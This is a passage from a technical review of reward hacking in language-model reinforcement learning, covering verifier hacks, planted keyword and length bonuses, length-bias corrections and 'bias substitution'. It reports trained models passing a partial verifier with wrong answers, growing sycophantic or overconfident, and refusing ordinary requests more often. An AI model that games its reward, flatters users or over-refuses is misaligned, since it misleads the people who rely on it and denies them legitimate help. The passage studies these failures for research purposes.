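The first term in the brackets, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is spillover. It is positive if the direction that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses, and negative if it favors correct responses over hacks. The second term, "hack bias", is direct reinforcement. It is never negative, and it grows with q because the more often the policy produces hacks, the more often training rewards them.

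The smallest case has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hack gains on the correct response only if it already makes up more than half of the responses the verifier accepts. Whichever of the two is more common gains on the other, even though both earn the same reward.

### The Gaussian experiment

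Moya and colleagues tested the formula on a policy for which they could compute everything exactly. The policy chooses among 48 fixed responses to each of eight prompts. For every prompt, 16 responses are correct, 16 are hacks and 16 are rejected. Each response has four numerical features with Gaussian noise, and the policy has four parameters, which all the responses share. On average, hacks have the features (1, 1, 0, 0) and correct responses have (1, −1, 0, 0), so the first feature separates accepted from rejected responses and the second separates hacks from correct ones. The verifier accepts two thirds of the responses at the start, and the researchers vary the share of those that are hacks.

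| Hacks among accepted responses at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Falls throughout |

The verifier's reward rises in all three cases. In the middle case, correctness rises at first because the policy is still replacing rejected responses, some of them with correct ones. The gain in acceptance is proportional to the square of the share of rejected responses, while the shift toward hacks is proportional to the share itself, if the directions s stay about the same. As rejected responses run out, the shift toward hacks therefore outweighs the gain in acceptance, and correctness falls. So training dynamics alone can make a gold score rise and then fall, with no heavy tail and no change in how the proxy relates to quality.

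The rejected responses also matter. The experimenters moved the average of the rejected responses along the second feature, keeping the hacked share at 30% and leaving the starting frequencies and rewards unchanged. When the rejected responses lay far on the same side as the correct ones, moving away from them meant moving toward hacks. Leakage was +1, and correctness rose briefly before starting to fall. When they lay on the hacks' side, leakage was −3, and correctness rose throughout.

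Moya and colleagues saw a stronger version of the effect in a half-billion-parameter language model. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence by given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hinted answer in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model had started out producing hacks and correct answers in equal numbers, the best KL-penalized policy would have kept them equal. When they also audited a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of responses were correct.

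### Where optimization ends and when it gets there

Regressional and extremal Goodhart describe how a proxy relates to quality, and so where optimizing it leads. With the "silver" bonus, optimization leads to nearly the same place at every difficulty setting. Unless a check forbids the word, a good text can include it with little or no loss of task score, so exact optimization would produce texts that satisfy as many checks as possible and contain "silver". The run that averaged all the checks was moving toward such texts, with the task score and the use of the word rising together. Neither Goodhart type distinguishes this run from one in which the word spread 20 steps sooner. The timing depends on how often the original model writes the word and on what else training can still improve. In the verifier experiments, where hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, the starting distribution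 also helps determine which of them the policy ends up producing.

Prime Intellect looked for a warning sign and found that the variance of the keyword reward within groups peaked within two steps of takeoff in every run with hacking. This timing follows mostly from arithmetic. The overall variance of a yes-or-no feature is f(1 − f), where f is the share of responses that have it. It is largest when f is one half, which is also where the company sets the takeoff point. The peak therefore confirms a hack that is already in half of the responses. Before takeoff, the word typically went from almost absent to half of all responses in about 20 steps. At step 50, "silver" was in most responses from the run with the unreachable task and probably in almost none from the run with seven checks, which crossed the halfway mark 27 steps later.

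## Subtracting length from a learned reward: the same sum with the sign reversed

In the experiments so far, researchers added a bias to a score they trusted. But developers often start with a reward model that already favors long answers, and they want to remove that preference. If the length bias were a separate added term, the learned reward would equal V + λb, and subtracting λb would leave the gold score V.

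Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The title is their name for a failure in which a correction makes a reward depend less on one feature, such as length, but optimization then changes another feature unrelated to quality, and quality does not improve.

### A length penalty in training

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, using GRPO on general instructions. The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty:

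reward model's score − λ · tokens/100

At λ = 8, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by 8 points. Lamparth and colleagues trained models with λ = 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions in its own words. For each trivia question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was correct.

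| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answer has higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

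Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 50% would mean that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The penalty shortened responses as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. But at λ = 8, the model was more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. At λ = 4, the changes were in the same direction but close to what chance could produce. Training without the penalty changed none of these measures noticeably, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

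The reward in these runs consists of a learned score and a penalty. There is no gold score, so nobody knows how much of the learned score reflects quality. MMLU and TriviaQA, whose questions are unlike the training prompts, show that the model got worse at trivia, but not whether its answers to ordinary instructions got worse or better.

### How much of the damage confidence explains

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging. Earlier studies found that models write longer answers when unsure, and that reward models score the same answer higher when its stated confidence is higher. Removing qualifications therefore shortens an answer and may also raise its score from the reward model.

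This would explain the rise in confidence, but accuracy fell by more than confidence rose. The gap between average confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 points at λ = 8. Higher confidence accounts for 4 of the additional 19 points and lower accuracy for 15. Sounding more certain doesn't by itself make an answer wrong, so the drop in accuracy needs another explanation.

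The model may have refused to answer more often. A refusal is very short and would count as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. They consider an increase unlikely, partly because rescaling the confidence scores would not undo the loss of accuracy, but that does not rule out refusals. They also cite Miao and colleagues, who used a similar penalty with PPO on three other models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals.

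The accuracy loss also varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. Sampling error on 1,000 questions would be only about 3 points in either direction, so the four runs must have differed a great deal. The training settings imply only four responses per step, all to the same prompt, or about 2,400 responses per run. With so little data per update, a large penalty could have damaged some of the models in ways that have little to do with the reward model's preferences. Training on the length penalty alone would test this. If accuracy fell just as far, a preference for confidence could not be the cause.

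The reward model's length bias had also done little harm. Without a penalty, responses grew by only 12 tokens, probably because training capped them at 256 tokens. At λ = 8, they were shorter than before training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), by contrast, GRPO on a learned reward doubled Qwen3-8B's average response on Arena-Hard from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the rewards by length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Controlling length is therefore compatible with large gains on at least one measure, in a case with more excess length to remove.

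### Why removing one bias changes another feature

Lamparth and colleagues explain the mechanism with a model in which the reward is an equally weighted sum of a response's quality, length and confidence, although only quality matters. Under the base policy, each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and somewhat better (0.3), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

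As with the gold score in the jointly normal model, the best KL-penalized policy moves each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by τ. With these invented correlations and τ = 1, the averages are:

| Feature | Reward: quality + length + confidence | Reward: quality + confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Subtracting exactly the right length bonus doubles the shift toward confidence, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. The bonus had favored long, hedged answers, which limited that shift. Subtracting it also lowers quality, because longer answers tended to be better.

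Part of this fall is due to scale, because removing the length term lowers the KL divergence at τ = 1 from 1.3 nats to 1. At an equal divergence of 1.3 nats, quality under the corrected reward would be 1.14, still below the quality of 1.3 under the uncorrected reward. Removing the length term also lowers the reward's correlation with quality from 0.81 to 0.71, because the two biases had partly canceled each other.

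If length is the only bias, however, subtracting it from quality + length improves quality when the comparison is fair. At equal KL divergence, average quality rises from 1.3 to 1.61. At τ = 1, subtraction lowers it from 1.3 to 1.0, which Lamparth and colleagues would classify as overcorrection because their main definitions compare policies at the same τ. They recommend a version of the correction that rescales the reward to its original size, which in this example also raises quality to 1.61.

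Their numerical example adds a small term for squared length and uses τ = 4. Length has a correlation of 0.5 with the second irrelevant feature and 0.3 with quality. Removing the length bonus lowers the second feature by 0.156 and quality by 0.094. Reward models fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons, in 50 repetitions, closely matched both predictions. The policy ends up with less of both irrelevant features, but this still counts as substitution because the definition includes any increase or decrease in another irrelevant feature. The term "substitution" fits better when the correlation is negative, because the second feature then rises.

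Real responses can have such negative correlations. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Responses that took the person's side anyway were about 125 characters shorter than others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor flattery as well as confidence. But in the GRPO runs, the penalty did not clearly change how often the model abandoned a right answer when a user questioned it.

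### Milder side effects in mathematics

A length penalty had less serious effects when a program checked the answers. In early 2026, two researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the reward

correctness · (1 − λs)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and s rises from 0 to 1 as a response gets longer compared with the other correct responses to the same problem. With λ = 0.4, a correct answer always scored at least 0.6 and a wrong one scored 0.

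At that setting, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition held up, although the check used only one attempt per problem. Side effects appeared on other tasks, such as counting the spelling errors in a long text, where the model's accuracy dropped from 94% to 84%. In half of its mistakes, it had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. After training with a stronger penalty, it often left out the parts of a program that needed no changes, although it was supposed to return the whole program. It included those parts when they needed editing. The models also more often refused requests involving fraud and deception without giving an explanation.

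When a hint led a model to change its answer, its written reasoning more often acknowledged relying on the hint, which was an improvement. The quality of answers to ordinary chat messages did not obviously change. The researchers judged none of the side effects critical.

The results may be milder than in the Skywork runs because the main part of the reward was a gold score for mathematics, with no preference for confident wording, and because the penalty could never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The shortcuts show that a side effect can arise without a second bias in the reward, because careful work takes more words.

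### Two corrections tested with best-of-64

A developer can estimate the length bias from the reward model's scores instead of choosing λ by hand. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published methods for correcting this bias. In Huang and colleagues' curve method, a developer plots the scores of many responses against their lengths, fits a smooth curve, and subtracts it from the scores. In the probe method, a developer finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. Fein and Lamparth helped devise the probe method, so the comparison includes their own work.

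They sampled 64 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter model. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Each of five reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt, with and without the corrections.

By the usual measure, the curve method worked. Over all AlpacaEval responses pooled together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares a response only with others to the same prompt. The table shows the average correlation within prompts:

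| Reward model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, curve | AlpacaEval, probe | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, curve | GSM8K, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
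| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |

With the curve method, the correlation strengthened on three of the five models for AlpacaEval and on four for GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, all three Skywork models switched from favoring longer answers to shorter ones. Even the largest of these correlations is modest, but selecting responses by score magnifies its effect on length. If scores and lengths are roughly normal, a correlation of −0.228 means the highest-scoring of 64 responses is on average about half a standard deviation shorter than a typical one.

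### How a pooled correlation can vanish while another appears

A small example shows how the two measurements can disagree. Two prompts have two answers each, and the reward model gives both answers to a prompt the same score:

| Prompt | Tokens | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A | 200 | 1 | −0.6 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | 400 | 3 | −0.2 |

Across all four answers, score and length have a correlation of 0.89, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting 0.8 points per 100 tokens brings that correlation to exactly zero. But the shorter answer now wins by 0.8 points on both prompts, whereas length originally made no difference to which answer won.

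The pooled correlation arose only because prompt B had longer answers and higher scores. This difference between prompts doesn't affect optimization, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the best-of-n choice nor the optimal KL-penalized policy. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine that constant, so a learned reward model may have almost any value for it.

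The same effect may explain why the curve method led to a preference for longer answers on GSM8K. If hard problems have long solutions and low scores, the fitted curve slopes downward, and subtracting it rewards length within each problem. Lamparth and colleagues recommend first subtracting each prompt's average length and average score. In the example, the estimated length effect would then be zero, so the correction would change nothing.

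### What happened to the selected answers

The effects on quality were mostly small. In a length-adjusted comparison on AlpacaEval, answers selected with the curve method won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time against those selected with the original reward. Two reward models did significantly worse with the method and two did significantly better. On GSM8K, the largest change was a drop of 3.6 percentage points for the Llama reward model, or about 29 of 807 problems.

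The probe method won significantly more than half of the AlpacaEval comparisons for four of the five reward models. For the Llama reward model it won 46.2%, the worst result for either method, even though it had moved the correlation between reward and length within prompts closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011. A low correlation with length within prompts therefore does not guarantee better selections. The removed direction may have carried information about quality, or the corrected reward may have favored some other feature. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other features in this test, so they cannot tell which.

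### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by checking how often it prefers the better one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a test set can always distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved elsewhere. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

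The proof uses the same kind of sum as before: quality plus length plus a second irrelevant feature. In the test set, the three are independent. The correction removes length perfectly, and every test score is fixed at that point. The developer then uses the corrected reward with one of four base policies, which differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. At τ = 1, removing the length term has these effects:

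| Correlation of length with second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

We can't tell from the test set which row applies, because that depends on the base policy's responses. Adding more test questions or measuring more features of the test responses doesn't help. If the correlations in the first column were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the second feature would rise and the proof would still work.

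Test scores still have some predictive value despite the theorem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found a rank correlation of 0.75 between reward models' test accuracy and their results under best-of-n, and 0.61 under PPO. The theorem also requires the test responses to be distributed differently from the base policy's. A developer who samples the test set from the base policy and knows τ can estimate the outcome without training, but the estimate is unreliable when optimization favors responses that are rare or missing in the sample.

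### Measurements that would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can distinguish the outcomes by optimizing against the reward with and without the correction and comparing the two policies. The developer has to measure the change in true quality and in the average of every other irrelevant feature. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by these same quantities. In practice, they recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two base policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy.

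They suggest subtracting only part of the estimated bias to separate two causes of lower quality. If some partial correction improves quality, the full one went too far, and if none does, the correction removed something useful. The GRPO runs roughly test this, since λ = 4 is half of λ = 8. TriviaQA accuracy was no better at λ = 4 than without a penalty, so there is no sign of a benefit from partial correction, although a penalty smaller than 4 might still have helped.

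None of the 30 surveyed publications on correcting reward biases reported enough to show that a bias was gone and had not moved to another feature. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, counting the new best-of-64 results. For example, when Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in their training data, their reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Of the other 25, 12 reported better results after optimization but did not track enough other features to tell whether the bias had moved.

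These measurements cover only the features a developer thought to list, and a policy may exploit one that isn't there. They also require a measure of true quality, which a developer working with a learned reward model usually lacks. With a composite proxy that has two known biases, such as length and confidence, researchers could subtract one and log the other along with V.

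## How learned biases differ from an added term

An added length bonus increases linearly with length, does not depend on quality, is the only bias present, and has a sign chosen by the experimenter. The gold score it is added to is correct by definition, even for strange text. Learned reward models can depart from each of these assumptions, which affects how well an experiment with a composite proxy predicts real reward hacking.

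### The shape of the length bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how a reward model's scores vary with length in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained an ordinary reward model on about 30,000 human comparisons of dialogue responses. They then gave a small neural network only the length of each response and trained it to produce outputs that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. The result is a curve of reward against length.

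The curve rose almost linearly for responses under 100 tokens. Beyond that, it was much flatter and in some cases sloped slightly downward.

Stretching a curve vertically doesn't change its correlation with the scores, so this method finds the shape of the bias but not its size, and gives no estimate of λ. The curve follows scores across many prompts, so it also includes any real difference in quality between short and long responses. The flattening after 100 tokens could mean that the bias fades, or that it continues but the longer responses were worse. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether people's preferences are independent of length.

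The shape of a learned bias matters. Suppose a reward model adds up to 1 point over the first 100 tokens, in proportion to length, and nothing after that. For responses spread evenly between 0 and 200 tokens, the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting this line leaves half of the bonus in place for responses under 100 tokens and creates a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 tokens beyond that length. If an experimenter used the line as a planted bonus, a policy that already wrote 150 tokens would be rewarded for writing more, although the real reward model would give it nothing extra, so the experiment would make hacking look more severe than it is.

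To correct the bias, Zhao and colleagues alternated every eight steps between refitting the curve and training the reward model. They trained the reward model to match human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. They compared the result with a linear length penalty and with ODIN, a method that splits the reward into a quality part and a length part.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The second column, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how often each reward model scored the longer of two responses higher. People preferred the longer one in 58% of pairs. The win rates are adjusted for length and come from GPT-4's comparisons of responses with those of the starting model. One test used best-of-8, and the other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For DPO,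 each reward model chose the preferred response in each pair.

| Reward model | Longer response scores higher | Best-of-8 win rate | Tokens | DPO win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 68.3% | 148 | 58.6% | 254 |
| Linear penalty | 63% | 69.2% | 144 | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 63% | 71.4% | 115 | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 57% | 72.6% | 125 | 62.2% | 174 |

The fitted curve also had the highest win rates with a second model, Gemma2-9B, but its shape may not be the reason. The linear penalty shortened the best-of-8 responses by only 4 tokens, so it was a weak correction, and a larger penalty might have done better. The fitted-curve method also retrained the reward model, while the penalty only adjusted its scores.

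The curve-fitting method that Lamparth and colleagues tested with best-of-64 also allows the bias to be nonlinear. It comes from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which reports an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons.

A learned length bias can also get steeper as responses get longer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) inferred separate rewards for adult and child audiences from examples of human responses, using eight measured features that included length. In both rewards, length and squared length had positive weights. For adults, these two terms add 0.20 points per 100 extra tokens at 574 tokens and 0.32 points at 1,480 tokens. Those were the average response lengths before and after the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the rewards without updating them. A straight-line bonus matched to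 the initial slope would make hacking look milder than it is here.

### Splitting the reward into quality and length

*ODIN* (2024) was an influential attempt to separate quality from length in a learned reward. Researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland gave a reward model one output for each. They trained the sum of the outputs to predict which response people preferred. Additional loss terms pushed the length output to correlate with token count and the quality output not to. They then discarded the length output and used the quality output for reinforcement learning.

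Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had already used a similar idea in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a small second model alongside the reward model to absorb the length bias, and added noise to the second model's input so that it could learn little about meaning. They also discarded this model before reinforcement learning.

ODIN almost eliminated the measured correlation between reward and length. One rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out human comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 gave higher ratings to policies trained on ODIN's quality output than to policies with similar response lengths trained on an ordinary reward model, except below about 210 tokens. In a small study, eight college students also preferred ODIN's responses at each of three matched lengths.

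The accuracy changed in opposite directions for two kinds of pairs:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The second column shows that some length bias remained. When people preferred the shorter response, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. People preferred the longer response in 66% of all pairs, so ODIN scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The near-zero correlation across all responses did not reflect this bias.

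According to *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), earlier corrections for length bias ignored the legitimate influence of length on people's preferences, which made reward models less accurate. The paper's method adjusts the reward to the prompt.

Suppose 100 extra tokens are worth 0.3 points on prompts that call for detail and −0.1 on simple questions, but a learned reward adds 0.2 on both. Removing the effect of length from the learned reward reduces the error on simple questions from 0.3 to 0.1 but increases it on prompts that call for detail from 0.1 to 0.3. If the learned reward is treated as a composite proxy, the right λ to subtract is 0.3 per 100 tokens on simple questions and −0.1 on prompts that call for detail, so no single value works for both.

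The size of this loss is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues trained their own versions of ODIN and found almost no change in overall accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and a gain of 1.4 points for Gemma2-9B. Accuracy still fell for both models on pairs where people preferred the longer response. As they point out, a reward model that ranked responses by length alone would be right on every such pair, so some of the lost accuracy did not reflect good judgment. None of these tests separates the pairs where extra length was useful from those where people simply liked a longer answer.

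An added bonus with the same weight λ for all prompts makes hacking look easier to detect and correct than it is with a learned reward. A policy trained on a learned reward might write much longer answers to some kinds of prompts and shorter ones to others, while the average length of its answers hardly changes.

### Several biases, some with an unexpected sign

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Four were recent and performed well on standard tests, and the fifth was an older model from OpenAssistant.

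The length test used grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer of about the same length (171 words), and a version of the right answer that a language model had made more verbose (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one. The correction is the probe method, which removes the length direction from the model's activations. The last column gives the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a broader test set, before correction.

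| Reward model | Short right answer | Long right answer | Long right answer, corrected | Correlation on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.37 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.27 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.30 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.47 |

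The older model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of equal length, but it usually chose the right answer when that answer was longer. The four newer models, by contrast, chose the right answer less often when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, which may have overcorrected and made the models penalize length. Part of the penalty could be justified, since padding a solution to nearly three times its length can make it less clear or introduce mistakes.

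In the last column, all five models gave higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench2, which seems to contradict this. But that correlation pools different prompts and doesn't hold quality fixed, so it can't show whether a reward model would favor extra length in an otherwise equal answer.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) also found that an earlier Skywork model penalized length, while another reward model, ArmoRM, was neutral. But the test used only three pairs of responses, so it adds little evidence.

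An experiment with a positive length bonus prepares researchers to look for longer responses. If the reward model penalizes length, a policy might leave out necessary steps, and a monitor that only checks for increasing length would miss the problem.

#### Which biases are easy to correct

Fein and colleagues found that removing one or a few directions from reward models' activations reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and position. To test for uncertainty bias, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right answers. The reward models then chose the right answers over wrong ones less often, by an average of 23 percentage points. With the directions removed, the drop was less than 2 points for every model.

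A reward model has position bias when its accuracy depends on where the right answer appears in a list of options. The older model favored the last option, and the newer ones tended to favor the first over the last. The correction clearly helped in some cases and had little effect in others.

Two other biases were harder to correct. One was agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. On one group of tasks, the same kind of correction lowered Skywork Qwen 8B's rate of following wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the model's rate of accepting correct suggestions on questions it had gotten wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

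The other was a sensitivity to writing style. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues don't expect a simple correction to work, because style is mixed up with content and its effect depends on the prompt.

The corrections that worked reduced overall accuracy only slightly. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but they would have accepted a drop of up to 5 points.

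Planted length and keyword bonuses resemble the learned biases that are easy to correct, because a program can measure the feature exactly and a researcher can subtract it without losing anything useful. Experiments with these bonuses therefore make reward hacking look easier to detect and correct than it would be for a bias such as agreement with the user. The experiments also leave out interactions between biases. In the newer reward models, the penalties for verbosity and hedging both favor short, confident answers, so together they could do more damage than an experiment with only one of them would show. Correcting one bias can also redirect optimization toward another.

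### A gold score that already favors length

A gold score that comes from a model may already contain the bias that the experimenter adds, as with CHERRL's clean judge. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length, although its training data contained no explicit preference for length. The paper's own correction lowered the correlation only to 0.47, and no other method tested lowered it further. Part of such a correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

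Suppose that extra length has no effect on true quality, but the gold score rises by 0.3 for each unit of length. The experimenter adds a bonus of 0.2 per unit:

| Reward per unit of length | What the experiment records | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy is rewarded 0.5 per unit of length, and the experiment counts 0.3 of this as quality. If responses grow by two units, the recorded gold score rises by 0.6 and the recorded bonus by 0.4, while true quality stays the same. The experiment would appear to show that the policy improved its answers and also gained a modest amount from the bonus.

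The error can be larger when too much length does harm. In the quadratic model with c = 0.5, the recorded bonus of 0.2 gives a loss of λ²/(4c) = 0.02. But the total bias is 0.5, so the true loss is 0.125, more than six times as large. The recorded gold score also peaks at a length that is already 0.3 units too long.

A comparison run with λ = 0 doesn't solve this problem, because the gold score's own bias still lengthens the responses. Without the planted bonus, the true loss in this example would be 0.045. Even with a perfect measure of quality, comparing the two runs would show only the additional loss of 0.08 from the bonus.

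A gold score that penalizes length, as some recent reward models do, misleads in the opposite direction. Suppose length still has no effect on true quality, the gold score falls by 0.3 per unit of length, and the planted bonus is 0.5 per unit. The policy then gains 0.2 for each additional unit. If responses grow by two units, the recorded gold score falls by 0.6, although the answers are no worse. A planted bonus of 0.3 would cancel the penalty, and the experimenter might conclude that a bonus of that size was harmless.

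*How2Everything* (2026) gives a real example of length inflating an apparent gain in quality. The researchers trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with a judge model's score as part of the reward. Without an additional reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer, responses grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times that length. Benchmark scores rose sharply, which the researchers considered consistent with exploiting length. An experimenter using such a judge as the gold score would have counted these gains as improvements.

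*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that human and model evaluators also tend to favor longer responses, and that two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, adjust for this. Both predict each preference from length and other factors, then remove the length term. The same adjustment could make a gold score less biased, but it would also remove credit for any real benefit of length.

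Before adding a length bonus, an experimenter can measure the gold score's existing length bias by padding some answers without adding information and scoring them again. If padding raises the gold score by 0.3 per unit of length, adding a bonus of 0.2 per unit brings the total bias to 0.5. In mathematics, scoring with a program that checks final answers avoids most of the existing bias.

### Quality judgments on unfamiliar text

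The gold part of a composite proxy penalizes drops in quality however unusual the text is, whereas a learned reward model can fail to penalize them on text unlike its training data.

Suppose a policy can replace ordinary answers with repetitive text. Ordinary answers have a true quality of 0.6, while the repetitive text has a true quality of 0.1 and earns a bonus of 0.2 for its extra length. If the bonus is added to an accurate gold score, switching to repetitive text lowers the total reward by 0.3, so optimization favors ordinary answers. Now suppose a learned reward model has the same length bias but was not trained on such text, and rates the quality of both at 0.6. Switching then raises the reward by 0.2 and lowers true quality by 0.5. An experiment that adds the bonus to the gold score would therefore make the length bias look harmless.

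This also limits what a developer can learn by measuring a reward model's bias in advance. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's reliance on a set of features as the weights of the linear combination of those features that best approximates the reward on a given set of responses, so the weights depend on the responses as well as the reward. For the reward model in the earlier example, which stops rewarding length at 100 tokens, the weight is 1 point per 100 tokens for responses below that length and 0 for those above it. When training changes the policy's responses, the weight measured at the start may no longer apply. The λ in a composite proxy, by contrast, stays the same throughout training.

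A composite proxy also makes hacking easier to detect, because the experimenter can compare the proxy U with the gold score V. A developer with only a learned reward has a single score. But if the gold score comes from a model, it can also fail under optimization, as Kim and Seo's gold model did when they trained on it directly. Adding a bonus to that score would not make it more reliable, and the experimenter would count some of the hacking as improvement.

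A planted bonus can make reward hacking look harder to fix than it is with a learned reward, because the bonus has a fixed weight, while a developer can retrain a learned reward on the policy's new responses. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, retraining the reward during policy training suppressed the growth in response length. The policy trained this way won 85.8% of comparisons with a standard instruction-tuned model, excluding ties, while the policy trained on the unchanged reward won 58.1%. When the researchers left length out of the reward, retraining made almost no difference, with win rates of 84.6% and 83.7%, so the benefit came from correcting the length bias. The researchers don't claim that retraining always improves win rates. Retraining also requires new information about what good responses look like, in this case human examples. If the people or models supplying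 that information favor length, the retrained reward may keep the bias.
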